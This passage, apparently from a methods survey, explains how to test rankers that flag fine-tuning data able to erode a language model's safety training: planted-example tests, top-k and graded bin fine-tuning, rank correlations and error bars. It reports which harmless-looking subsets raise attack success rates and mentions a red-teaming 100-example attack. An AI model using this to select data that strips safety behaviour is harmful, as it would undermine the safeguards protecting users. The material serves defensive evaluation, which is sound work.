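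On JailbreakBench with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, all five gradient methods scored a perfect 1.000 without refusals. With 100 refusals in the data alongside the 70 unsafe examples, they scored between 0.369 and 0.596. A ranker that recognised harmful requests perfectly but couldn't tell a harmful answer from a refusal would put all 170 examples at the top in random order and score about 70/170, or 0.41. Three of the five methods scored 0.369, no better than this ranker, and their perfect scores without refusals came from recognising the topic.

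Other rankers may not fail in the same way. The four attribution-style methods in the table compare examples only with unsafe references. Bi-Anchor and LARF also subtract the similarity to refusals, which should help with this kind of distractor, but the benchmark's published comparison includes neither.

The choice of reference also matters a great deal. On a third model, Pythia-1b, LESS's score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002 when Jiao and colleagues replaced the labelled reference answers with unsafe answers that the trained model had written. A random ranking would have scored about 0.007.

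### Pan et al.: a smaller needle

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with more clean data, 41,573 UltraChat conversations. To these it added either 97 unsafe examples and 127 refusals from ToxicChat, or about 65 unsafe examples and 121 refusals from XSTest-Response. The paper gives the unsafe share as below 0.025%, but its counts give about 0.23% and 0.16%. A random ranking would therefore score around 0.002.

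Their ranker, DABUF, measures how closely each training example's gradient aligns with the gradient of known unsafe examples. To find those unsafe examples, they ran Llama Guard 3 over the training data and had people check the examples it flagged, which always numbered fewer than 200.

On ToxicChat, DABUF had the highest AUPRC, at 0.520 with Llama-3-8B, against 0.445 for Wildguard. DABUF's top 100 contained 51 of the 97 planted examples, and Wildguard's contained 46. On XSTest-Response, Wildguard had a higher AUPRC than DABUF, at 0.859 against 0.741. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the explicit harm in XSTest-Response, which is the kind of content Wildguard was trained to recognise.

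DABUF's recall figures seem inflated because they count some examples that its developers had already given it. The reference examples came from the same training data that DABUF then searched, and recall was calculated over all the planted examples. A cleaner test would remove the reference examples before calculating recall.

### Planted labels are a poor stand-in for damage

A planting test assumes that the examples labelled unsafe are the ones that cause the damage. Both groups checked this by deleting the top examples in each ranking and retraining, and the results often did not match the labels.

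Pan and colleagues found that DABUF and Llama Guard 3 each had 57 planted examples in their top 100 on XSTest-Response. But after they deleted DABUF's top 100 from the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3-8B was 5%, and after they deleted Llama Guard 3's, it was 50%, the same as with nothing deleted. The two lists may have missed different planted examples or included different harmless ones. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the test had only 20 requests and the two rates correspond to one and ten harmful answers.

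The disagreement is even odder in DATE-LM. With Llama-3.1-8B and no refusals in the data, Rep-Sim scored at least 0.98 on all three sources, and LESS scored between 0.50 and 0.77. Yet deleting the top 30 examples from LESS's ranking left a safer model every time. On JailbreakBench, the ASR was 60.0% with nothing deleted, 55.3% after deleting LESS's 30, and 74.0% after deleting Rep-Sim's. Removing unsafe examples is unlikely to have made the model that much worse. These ASRs average five rounds of answers, not five training runs, so differences between training runs could explain much of the gap. Still, the results don't support the idea that the better detector picks the more damaging examples.

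The planted examples also account for only part of the harm. Across three models and three sources, adding them raised ASR by 4 to 24 points. Models trained on the ordinary conversations alone already answered up to 62% of the test requests harmfully. Some of that harm may come from models that had little safety training to lose, and some from conversations that the benchmark counts as safe.

That last possibility is the main objection to planted labels. The point of a data risk ranker is to find damaging examples that look harmless. If one of the 10,000 UltraChat conversations is a cheerful bulleted list that badly weakens refusals, a good ranker will put it near the top, and the test will count this as a mistake. A content filter avoids this penalty, which is one reason to be wary when Wildguard comes first. A planting test measures how well a tool detects unsafe text, so anyone who wants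 to measure damage has to train on the examples.

### Training on the top k

To test the outcome, score the dataset, take the top $k$ examples, fine-tune an aligned model on those alone, and measure its ASR. Then repeat the fine-tuning and measurement with several random draws of $k$ examples from the same dataset, keeping all settings fixed.

He et al. (2024) introduced the test design that later work followed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time, with five seeds, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of them harmfully. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, its attack success rate (ASR) was 13.0%. After training on the 100 examples whose hidden states were most similar to those of harmful answers, it was 71.0%, slightly higher than the 65.8% from training on 100 openly harmful examples. Training on examples selected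 by the gradient method, Bi-Anchor, gave an ASR of 66.5%.

Training on all of Alpaca led to an ASR of only 34.6%, about half the ASR from 100 well-chosen examples. On Dolly, the ASR was 53.3% with Bi-Anchor's top 100 examples, 31.8% with the hidden-state method's and 8.2% with random examples. These results were evidence that harmless-looking data varies enormously in risk. As a test of a ranker, they are now mostly of historical interest because they cover an old model and a tiny part of each dataset.

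Guan and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples, but reported the average harm grade of the answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, instead of an ASR. The original model averaged 1.18. Training on random examples barely changed the average (1.13 for Alpaca and 1.21 for Dolly), while training on the top 100 from Self-Inf-N raised it to 3.47 and 3.71. Bi-Anchor's top 100 gave 3.52 and 3.40, so the two rankers look about equally good on this test. Testers should also read some of the answers, because models trained on the very short examples that raw self-influence picks became harmful, but their replies were too short to be of much practical use.

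Later studies used larger samples and newer models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on the 1,000 examples that LARF ranked highest in Alpaca or Dolly, and tested each model on three public lists of harmful requests, DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. In all 18 comparisons, LARF's top 1,000 led to a higher ASR than the average of three random draws. For Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on Alpaca examples, the ASR on DirectHarm4 was 49.5% with LARF's selection and 22.5% with random examples.

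Zhang and colleagues ran the same 18 comparisons with six rankers. The top-ranked examples from their own ranker, DataShield, did the most damage in 16 comparisons, and LARF's did the most in the other two. For Llama 3 and Alpaca, DataShield's top 1,000 examples led to an ASR of 63.75% on DirectHarm4, compared with 50.5% for LARF's and 36.75% for random examples.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a different ranker, also called DataShield, by combining the hidden states of three models. They compare it with its rivals by deleting the top of each ranking and training on what remains. This measures how much deleting that data helps, so the results can't go in the same table as the ones above.

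### What happens at the other end

A score that puts damaging examples at the top should put safer ones at the bottom, and testing this takes only one more set of training runs. He et al. ran this test for several versions of their scores. The table gives the ASR after training on 100 examples.

| Dataset and score | Top 100 | Random 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, harmful anchor only | 46.6% | 13.0% | 53.1% |
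| Alpaca, both anchors | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, harmful anchor only | 4.9% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, both anchors | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |
| GSM8K, both anchors | 53.4% | 41.0% | 19.4% |
| GSM8K, hidden states | 18.3% | 41.0% | 47.3% |

On Alpaca, ranking with the harmful anchor alone put harmful examples at the bottom, which a top-k test would have missed. Adding the safe anchor fixed this. On Dolly, the harmful anchor alone failed even at the top, and adding the safe anchor only partly fixed the ranking. The bottom 100 examples still did about twice as much damage as a random 100. That difference may be noise, because the standard deviation for the bottom examples was 12 points across five runs. Even so, the result doesn't support treating the bottom of that ranking as safe.

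The last row shows the hidden-state score that gave 71% on Alpaca. On GSM8K, its ranking was reversed. He et al. suggest that hidden states are a noisier signal than gradients because they don't capture how training changes a model.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,000 Dolly examples and tested it on DirectHarm4. Training on randomly chosen examples raised the model's attack success rate (ASR) from 12.75% to 37.0%.

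| Ranker | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 91.00% | 2.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.50% | 66.75% |
| LARF | 81.50% | 9.50% |
| Bi-Anchor | 79.25% | 55.50% |
| GradSafe | 77.50% | 65.00% |

Here, Llama Guard 3 ranks examples by its estimated probability that each one is unsafe. GradSafe compares gradients too, but it replaces every answer with "Sure", so its score depends only on the request.

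The best and worst of the last four rankers are only five points apart at the top of the ranking but 57 points apart at the bottom. LARF's bottom examples left the model safer than it was before training. The examples that Llama Guard rated least risky raised the model's ASR to five times the original, and a team choosing "safe" Dolly examples would have done better to pick them at random than to use Llama Guard's ranking.

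Li and colleagues found the same weakness in GradSafe. With Llama 3 and Dolly, GradSafe's top 1,000 examples did more damage than LARF's on two of the three request lists, so it would have won a top-k test there. But training on its bottom 1,000 led to an ASR of 67% on HarmBench, compared with 39.25% for random examples and 5.5% for LARF's bottom 1,000. LARF's bottom examples did less damage than random ones in all 18 comparisons, and in 16 of them the trained model was safer than the original model.

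SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the data, can't be judged from these tables because its top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 examples have exactly the same ASR in all 18 of Li and colleagues' comparisons. This is almost certainly a copying error, and most of the same numbers reappear in Zhang and colleagues' tables. Readers should also check which end of the ranking is meant, because Li and colleagues call the riskiest examples "bottom ranked" in their introduction and "top ranked" in their results.

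### The random baseline

A top-k result is the difference between the score after fine-tuning on the top-ranked examples and the score after fine-tuning on random ones. The random baseline deserves more attention than it gets. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each fine-tuned Llama 3.1 three times on 1,000 random Dolly examples, with the same learning rate and number of passes. On DirectHarm4, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 54.0% and Zhang and colleagues measured 21.5%. Their results for LARF's top 1,000 examples were close, at 84.0% and 82.75%. LARF therefore beats random selection by 30 points in the first paper and 61 in the second, mostly because the random baselines differ.

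Some of the gap may come from differences in training, such as batch size. But the second group's baselines also look suspicious. On each of the three models, their random baseline has the same ASR on HEx-PHI for Alpaca as for Dolly, to two decimal places, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

This affects the table of Dolly results above. For Llama 3 on DirectHarm4, Li and colleagues measured a random ASR of 55.25%. If that is more accurate than 37.0%, the bottom examples from Bi-Anchor are about as harmful as random ones instead of much more harmful, and those from Llama Guard and GradSafe are worse than random by about 10 points instead of nearly 30. Comparisons between rankers in the same paper are more reliable, since the baseline cancels out.

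Random draws also vary. In He and colleagues' tests, the ASR for 100 random Alpaca examples averaged 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. For GSM8K, the average was 41.0% and the standard deviation was 17.5 points. That is more than the 12-point lead of Bi-Anchor's top 100, so comparing it with a single random draw could have made the ranker look excellent or useless.

Beating random selection is a low bar. He and colleagues also picked 100 Alpaca examples at random from those whose instructions contained words such as "Calculate" or "Convert". Training on these maths questions led to an ASR of 56.3%, and training on 100 random lists led to 39.4%. Bi-Anchor's lead is 53 points over random selection but only 10 over the maths questions. A ranker that needs a gradient for every example ought to beat a keyword search, and including one in the test makes it possible to measure the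 margin.

### Choosing k

With planted examples, $k$ can be however many examples someone can check or is willing to delete. If the test involves training runs, a larger $k$ usually also means more training steps. Li and colleagues trained for 375 steps (three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 8), while He and colleagues trained for 25. More training can do more damage whatever the examples are, so an ASR for the top 100 isn't comparable with one for the top 1,000. Each needs its own baseline of the same number of randomly chosen examples.

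The same $k$ also covers a different share of each dataset. The top 1,000 examples are about 2% of Alpaca but about 7% of Dolly, so a ranker could look worse on Dolly simply because the test goes further down the list.

Testers should fix $k$ before they see any results. Someone who tries ten values and reports the best one will make almost any ranker look good. A team that plans to delete a certain number of examples should also test half and double that number, in case the plan changes.

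### When the top is all that matters

A top-k test is the right test for some jobs. Suppose a team suspects that someone has slipped openly unsafe examples into its data, and its reviewers have time to read 100. They need as many of the planted examples as possible among those 100, and the order of the rest doesn't matter. Precision and recall at 100 measure this directly, because the labels mark what the team wants to find rather than a proxy for it. In the ToxicChat test of Pan and colleagues, the reviewers would have found 51 unsafe examples with DABUF and 16 with OpenAI's moderation tool.

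Red-teamers also need only the worst examples, because they want to know how much damage a small, harmless-looking upload can do. Guan and colleagues' 100-example attack is a sound test of this threat, even though the Self-Inf-N ranking is very inaccurate further down.

The test also takes little compute, so developers can use it to compare versions of a score. Li and colleagues had to decide which layer of Llama 3 to take hidden states from, so they ranked Alpaca once for each layer from the 11th to the 31st and fine-tuned on each top 1,000. The examples selected using the 13th layer, which their refusal-counting method had already picked, did the most damage. If a version's top examples do no more harm than random ones, as with the harmful-anchor score on Dolly, a developer can drop that version without further testing, because the order of the remaining thousands hardly matters.

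## Train on every part of the ranking

A graded test covers the thousands of examples that a top-k test leaves out. It requires one training run per bin, so it uses several times as much compute.

### The procedure

1. Score every example in the dataset and sort the examples from riskiest to least risky.
2. Cut the sorted list into $m$ bins of equal size, S1 to S$m$.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same aligned model on each bin, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes.
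4. Give every model the same harmful requests, use the same judge, and calculate an ASR for each bin, $h_1$ to $h_m$.
5. Report all $m$ values in order, the spread $h_1-h_m$, and whether the curve is monotone, which here means $h_1\ge h_2\ge\dots\ge h_m$.

Every copy has to start from the original aligned model. If the model trained on S1 were then trained on S2, its second ASR would include the damage from S1. If a paper can print only one thing, it should be the full list of values, because readers can work out the spread and the verdict from the list but can't recover the list from those two.

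### How many bins, and how big

Two bins only compare the top half with the bottom half. Three can reveal a dip or a hump in the middle, but a ranker with no signal will still put three bins in the right order one time in six by chance. With five bins, that falls to one time in 120. More bins make the test stricter, but each contains fewer examples, and neighbouring bins become so alike that a good ranker may fail because two of them swapped places. Five is a reasonable default. A team that will sort its data into accept, review and reject should also place its cut-offs between bins, because the ASR for a whole bin can't be used to judge a cut-off inside it.

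Bins with equal numbers of examples get equal numbers of training steps, so a difference in ASR between bins can't come from the number of steps. The bins may still contain very different amounts of text. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) used a three-bin test to find which properties make instruction data useful, and they cut each ranking into thirds by total tokens. That equalises the amount of text, but a bin of short examples then contains more examples. Equal numbers of examples suit a risk ranker better, because people delete or accept whole examples. The tester should then report the average answer length in each bin.

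The training must also be strong enough to do visible damage but not so strong that every bin ruins the model. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for their graded test than for their study of parameter drift, because they wanted more damage to measure.

Bins shouldn't overlap. If a tester trains on the top 20%, then the top 40%, and so on, each set includes all the higher-ranked examples, so averaging hides a badly ranked stretch. In the invented ranking from earlier, with ASRs of 60, 5, 30, 5 and 40%, the jump from 5% to 30% disappears because the average for the top 60% is slightly lower than for the top 40%. Windows that share half their examples have a similar problem, because neighbouring models train on much of the same data and the curve looks smoother than it should.

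Gaps between bins are less of a problem, and they save compute. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) left large gaps when they tested web text ranked by quality score for the *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report*, which describes an open language model with two billion parameters. They took five chunks from one dataset of 609 billion tokens, starting at the top of the ranking and at 15, 30, 45 and 60% of the way down, and trained a small model on 8.4 billion tokens from each. The five runs used about 2% of the compute needed to train the full-sized model once on the whole dataset. But this approach could miss a stretch within a gap where the ranking is poor, and it left nearly all of the bottom 40% untested.

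### Two controls

A graded test needs at least one random bin, and preferably several, each a random sample of the same size as the other bins. Risky bins should produce a higher ASR than the random bins, and safe bins a lower one. The test also needs the model's ASR before any fine-tuning, which is the only way to tell whether a "safe" bin is actually safe. If ASR falls steadily from 60% for the riskiest bin to 20% for the safest, but was 2% before fine-tuning, then every bin made the model less safe.

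Zhang and colleagues' test of the Llama Guard 3 ranking of Dolly shows why the random bin matters. The top and bottom 1,000 examples both did more harm than random examples, so the middle of the ranking was presumably safer than either end. Without the random bin, the gap of about 16 points between the top and bottom ASRs would have suggested that the ranker worked but separated examples weakly.

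### The SQSD experiment

Wang and colleagues took 5,000 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, ranked each set with two versions of SQSD and five other scores, and cut every ranking into five bins of 1,000. They did this for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, producing 210 fine-tuned models. They trained each model with LoRA for ten passes over its bin, about 1,250 steps, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge its answers.

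The main test questions are CategoricalHarmfulQA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) published with *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, a paper on restoring safety after fine-tuning. It covers 11 categories of harm, such as fraud and malware, each with five subcategories of ten questions, for a total of 550. The published ASRs are consistent with this total (71.27%, for example, is 392 out of 550), so one extra harmful answer raises an ASR by 0.18 percentage points.

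The table gives the ASR (%) for Qwen3-8B after training on each fifth of Dolly. SQSD appears twice, once for each source of unsafe text.

| Ranker | Spread | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (Beaver) | 68.72 | 71.27 | 29.45 | 10.18 | 7.27 | 2.55 |
| SQSD (Aegis) | 42.54 | 45.27 | 28.36 | 15.45 | 4.55 | 2.73 |
| LARF | 83.09 | 84.18 | 70.91 | 12.73 | 18.91 | 1.09 |
| Reward model | 54.37 | 59.82 | 14.91 | 4.55 | 13.82 | 5.45 |
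| Self-Inf-N | 27.45 | 48.36 | 34.73 | 7.27 | 36.36 | 20.91 |
| Bi-Anchor (gradients) | −12.19 | 3.45 | 28.91 | 38.73 | 22.36 | 15.64 |
| Bi-Anchor (hidden states) | −16.00 | 9.64 | 16.36 | 52.18 | 27.64 | 25.64 |

Only the two SQSD curves are monotone. Across all three models and both datasets, SQSD was monotone in 10 of 12 settings. The reward model and the gradient version of Bi-Anchor were each monotone in one of six settings, and the other scores in none. Wang and colleagues count the reward model's one setting as monotone even though S2 and S3 tie at an ASR of 6.00%.

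SQSD's two failures get the same cross in the results table, but they differ greatly in size. With Llama 3.1 and Dolly, the Aegis version's ASR rose from 21.45% in S2 to 36.36% in S3, which is 82 more harmful answers. With Llama-2 and Alpaca, the Beaver version's ASR rose from 1.45% to 2.00% and later from 0.00% to 0.18%, which is three more harmful answers and then one more.

### Different criteria pick different winners

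On Qwen3-8B and Dolly, LARF wins on spread by 14 points, but SQSD wins on monotonicity. LARF fails the monotonicity test only because S4, which it ranked as safer than S3, did about six points more harm. This error would matter little to a team that wanted to discard the riskiest 40%, because LARF put two very damaging bins at the top and three much milder ones below them. But a team that planned to accept S4 unread and send S3 to reviewers would accept the more harmful bin and review the less harmful one.

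The reward model has the opposite weakness. Its average spread over the six settings is 43.76 points, nearly the same as the Aegis version alone (44.45) and not far below SQSD (49.86). Yet the Aegis version was monotone in five settings and the reward model in only one. The reward model's S1 did the most harm in every setting, so it would pass a top-k test each time, but its S5 did the least harm only once. With Llama 3.1 and Alpaca, its ASRs for S1 to S5 were 70.18, 7.45, 34.00, 15.45 and 15.82%. A plausible explanation is that a content score separates out the few questionable examples in a dataset but ranks the remaining, harmless-looking ones more or less arbitrarily.

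A larger spread needn't mean that a ranker judges single examples better. Every ranker divided the same 5,000 Dolly examples into five bins, so if each example did a fixed amount of harm, the average ASR across the bins would be the same for every ranker. On Qwen3-8B, it is 37.6% for LARF, 24.1% for SQSD (Beaver) and 19.3% for SQSD (Aegis). Part of this difference may be chance, but it suggests that the harm a bin does depends on which examples are grouped together. LARF's larger spread may come partly from grouping examples that reinforce each other.

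### Rank correlations

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish LARF's one swap from Bi-Anchor's upside-down ranking, but rank correlations do. The two common ones equal 1 for a perfect order and −1 for an exactly reversed one, and they average 0 over random orders.

Spearman's correlation compares each bin's predicted place with its actual place once the bins are sorted by ASR. If $d_i$ is the difference for bin $i$, and there are no ties,

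$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

LARF ranks bins S1, S2 and S5 correctly but swaps S3 and S4. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$.

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs. Five bins form ten pairs, and a pair is concordant if the bin ranked riskier did more harm and discordant if it did less. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

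LARF has nine concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so $\tau=(9-1)/10=0.8$. For the same model and dataset, $\tau$ is 0.6 for the reward model, 0.4 for Self-Inf-N, 0 for gradient Bi-Anchor and −0.4 for the hidden-state version. All five get a cross for monotonicity.

The next table summarises the six settings for each ranker, calculated from the published ASRs. A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant.

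| Ranker | Monotone settings | Average spread (points) | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (Aegis) | 5 of 6 | 44.5 | 0.97 |
| SQSD (Beaver) | 5 of 6 | 55.3 | 0.93 |
| Reward model | 1 of 6 | 43.8 | 0.55 |
| LARF | 0 of 6 | 33.8 | 0.32 |
| Bi-Anchor (gradients) | 1 of 6 | 6.7 | 0.17 |
| Bi-Anchor (hidden states) | 0 of 6 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Self-Inf-N | 0 of 6 | 6.5 | −0.10 |

SQSD is still well ahead, so its lead doesn't depend on the strict monotonicity test. But LARF, which was never monotone, orders the bins better on average than gradient Bi-Anchor, which was monotone once. LARF's results also vary by model, with $\tau$ averaging 0.7 on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 but −0.45 on Llama-2.

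Rank correlations ignore the size of a mistake. Swapping bins with ASRs of 0.00% and 0.18% counts as much as swapping bins with ASRs of 7% and 36%. It therefore helps to also report the largest rise, which is the largest amount by which a bin's ASR exceeds that of a bin ranked riskier. On Qwen3-8B and Dolly, this is 6 percentage points for LARF, 9 for the reward model and 29 for Self-Inf-N.

*DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes a test of scores for choosing training datasets, uses Pearson's correlation for a similar reason. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it reflects the spacing between results as well as their order. On Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the correlation calculated from bin numbers and ASRs is 0.92 for LARF and 0.89 for SQSD (Beaver). LARF again scores higher, because SQSD's curve drops steeply after S1 and then flattens out.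 This is a questionable reason to prefer LARF as a risk ranker, since a dataset may really contain a few very damaging examples and many mild ones.

### How far to trust the comparison

Wang and colleagues ran all the rival rankers themselves, and another group got better results from one of them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, gradient Bi-Anchor's S5 did more harm than its S1 in three of six settings. When Zhang and colleagues ran Bi-Anchor, the top 1,000 examples did more harm than the bottom 1,000 in all 18 comparisons. They were promoting their own ranker, so they had no obvious reason to make Bi-Anchor look good. Both results can be right, because Zhang and colleagues used partly different models and took more extreme slices of larger datasets. Still, the results from one group's version of Bi-Anchor aren't enough reason to rule it out when choosing a ranker.

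A similar doubt applies to LARF on Llama-2. Wang and colleagues searched for the safety-sensitive layer from layer 11 upwards and chose layer 11, so an earlier layer might have worked better.

For SQSD, on the other hand, Wang and colleagues sometimes replaced a starting checkpoint whose scores predicted the damage poorly. They mark three of the 12 settings as using the third or fourth checkpoint on the list, and all three gave monotone curves. If the first choices failed because their curves weren't monotone, keeping them would have meant 7 successes out of 12 instead of 10. Two of the other successes use a Llama-2 checkpoint that one table labels the most sensitive and another lists fifth. Even 7 of 12 would be much better than one of six, but 10 of 12 overstates how well SQSD would do for someone who has to pick a checkpoint before seeing any results.

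At least one row of the table also seems to contain an error. For Self-Inf-N on Llama 3.1 and Dolly, S3, S4 and S5 all have an ASR of exactly 27.64%, although a reward model gave quite different scores to the answers to the same questions. This doesn't affect the verdict, since S2 had already done more harm than S1.

The experiment has no random bin and no ASR for the models before fine-tuning. It also reports only one result per bin, with no repeated seeds, so some of the small swaps may be chance. The Safety Score, a reward model's average mark for the answers (higher is safer), partly makes up for the missing ASR. Qwen3-8B scored about 5.0 before fine-tuning, and the best of its 70 fine-tuned versions, each trained on one bin, scored 3.70. By this measure, even SQSD's safest bin made the model noticeably less safe, although its ASR of 2.55% looks close to harmless.

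### What the ablations add

An ablation removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Wang and colleagues did this for SQSD (Beaver) on Qwen3-8B and Dolly, and reran the graded test on each reduced version.

| Version | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Spread | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SQSD | 71.27 | 29.45 | 10.18 | 7.27 | 2.55 | 68.72 | 1.0 |
| Updates not scaled to length 1 | 13.09 | 31.64 | 41.27 | 16.91 | 0.55 | 12.54 | 0.2 |
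| Danger direction only | 68.36 | 21.27 | 5.82 | 16.36 | 3.82 | 64.54 | 0.8 |
| Safety direction only | 27.09 | 12.00 | 12.36 | 9.45 | 6.18 | 20.91 | 0.8 |
| Less sensitive starting point | 38.36 | 28.00 | 10.00 | 10.91 | 1.09 | 37.27 | 0.8 |

All four reduced versions lose monotonicity, and Wang and colleagues conclude that every component is necessary. Judging by the curves, scaling the updates matters most for the order. Without it, the highest scores go to very short answers, averaging 12 tokens in S1. These answers have large gradients because the first token and the end marker are both hard to predict, and there are few other tokens to dilute them. But short answers aren't especially dangerous. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by answer length alone, the bin with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, had an ASR of only 1.82%.

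The danger direction alone separates the ends of the ranking almost as well as the full method, with a spread only four points smaller. Dropping the safety direction mainly disrupts the order in the lower middle, where S4 becomes almost three times as harmful as S3. The other two versions fail by only two and five harmful answers out of 550, but they lose much more in spread, which pass/fail results don't show. A less sensitive starting point nearly halves the spread, and using the safety direction alone cuts it by more than two-thirds.

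### The same test for data quality

People who build training datasets use the same design to check quality scores, where a good bin is one that makes a model more capable. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), for example, ranks training examples by an audit score, cuts them into quarters of 1,373 examples and trains a small language model on each. The model's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.285 for the lowest quarter to 0.335, 0.383 and 0.411, and the order is the same on both seeds. The paper calls this a dose-response test, a term from medicine.

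The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes showing a model better documents more often, with a different weight for each quality tier. Every tier boundary affects the training mix, so a classifier that only separates good documents from bad ones isn't enough, and tests need to cover the whole range.

At NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested much finer bins for *Nemotron-CC*, a dataset of trillions of tokens of web text. They used three classifiers to sort documents into 20 quality buckets. They tested each bucket by training a partly trained model with eight billion parameters on 50 billion more tokens, 34% from the bucket and 66% from the usual mix. The top bucket did far better than all the others, while the next seven hardly differed. They used these results to regroup the 20 buckets into five levels, one of which contains six of the original buckets and nearly half the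 tokens. A team with a risk ranker could also start with narrow bins, merge the ones that do about the same harm, and put its cut-offs where the measured harm drops.

Quality curves aren't always monotone either. Luo and colleagues found that training on documents with higher quality scores sometimes made models worse at HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. They prefer training on each part of the ranking separately to training only on the top, which shows just the average quality above a threshold.

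Necula and colleagues traced one such failure to its cause. Their 48 training runs covered four properties, three bins, two models and two datasets. One property was alignment, meaning how closely an answer matches its prompt in content. The most aligned third of the Natural Instructions dataset produced the best models, as expected, but on the FLAN dataset the middle third did. They suspected that the cause was another property, the length of the answer relative to the prompt, which predicted usefulness more consistently than alignment did. On FLAN, 49% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the middle third for alignment, and only 20% were in the top third. When they removed the high-ratio examples, divided the remaining data into thirds by alignment again and retrained, the middle third no longer rivalled the top third. They used a single seed, so the result needs repeating, but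 the method would carry over directly to a risk ranker whose S4 does more harm than its S3. The tester would look for a property that the most damaging examples in S4 share, remove every example with that property from the dataset, and run the graded test again.

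## Decide whether the pattern is more than noise

If a tester repeats a graded test with different harmful requests or different seeds, the curve will change. So when training on one bin produces a more harmful model than training on the bin ranked above it, either the ranking is wrong or the difference is due to chance. The test questions are a small sample of the harmful requests people could make, and each training run depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples. Adding more questions or more training runs reduces only the noise from that source.

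### Noise from the test questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the ASR on the questions drawn and the ASR on the whole pool. For $n$ independent questions and an ASR of $p$, written as a fraction,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}.$$

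With 550 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points at an ASR of 50% and 0.6 points at 2%. The second formula applies to the gap between two bins. A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

One of SQSD's two failures was on Llama-2 and Alpaca, with BeaverTails as the source of unsafe text.

| Bin | ASR | Harmful answers out of 550 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
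| S1 | 30.00% | 165 | 26.3–34.0% |
| S2 | 1.45% | 8 | 0.7–2.8% |
| S3 | 2.00% | 11 | 1.1–3.5% |
| S4 | 0.00% | 0 | 0.0–0.7% |
| S5 | 0.18% | 1 | 0.0–1.0% |

From S2 to S3 the ASR rises by 0.55 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference (0.8 points). From S4 to S5 it rises by a single answer.

The table uses Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The more common interval, $p\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, has zero width for S4 because all 550 answers were safe, even though the model could still give a harmful one.

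All five models answered the same questions, so a tester can compare them question by question. Miller recommends this because two models usually do badly on the same questions, and pairing their answers removes that shared variation from the comparison. Wang and colleagues don't publish the answers, but the evidence for a real reversal would be strongest if the 11 questions that the S3 model answered harmfully included all 8 that the S2 model did. The models would then differ on only three questions, with the S3 model giving the harmful answer each time. If either model were equally likely to give the harmful answer on each of those three, this would happen by chance one time in eight.

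The first reversal did not appear when the same trained models were tested on two other benchmarks. From S2 to S3, the ASR fell from 5.96% to 3.65% on AdvBench and from 24.83% to 19.66% on HEx-PHI.

SQSD's other failure, the jump from S2 to S3 on Llama 3.1 and Dolly, looks like more than noise. The difference of 14.9 points is 5.5 times its standard error. Wang and colleagues also found the same reversal on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, so the choice of questions doesn't explain it.

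A tick for monotonicity can be as unreliable as a cross. For Qwen3-8B and Alpaca, SQSD (Beaver) received a tick although its ASRs in S2 (19.09%) and S3 (18.73%) differed by only two harmful answers, 105 against 103.

These standard errors are probably too small, because the questions aren't independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues use ten questions for each subcategory of harm, and a model that answers one question about a subject will often answer the next. If the correlation between two answers in the same subcategory is $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+9r}$, or 1.7 when $r$ is 0.2. Miller measured a factor of three in a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so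 the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Even if the standard errors here were 2.5 times as large, the reversal on Llama 3.1 would be 2.2 standard errors.

### Noise from training

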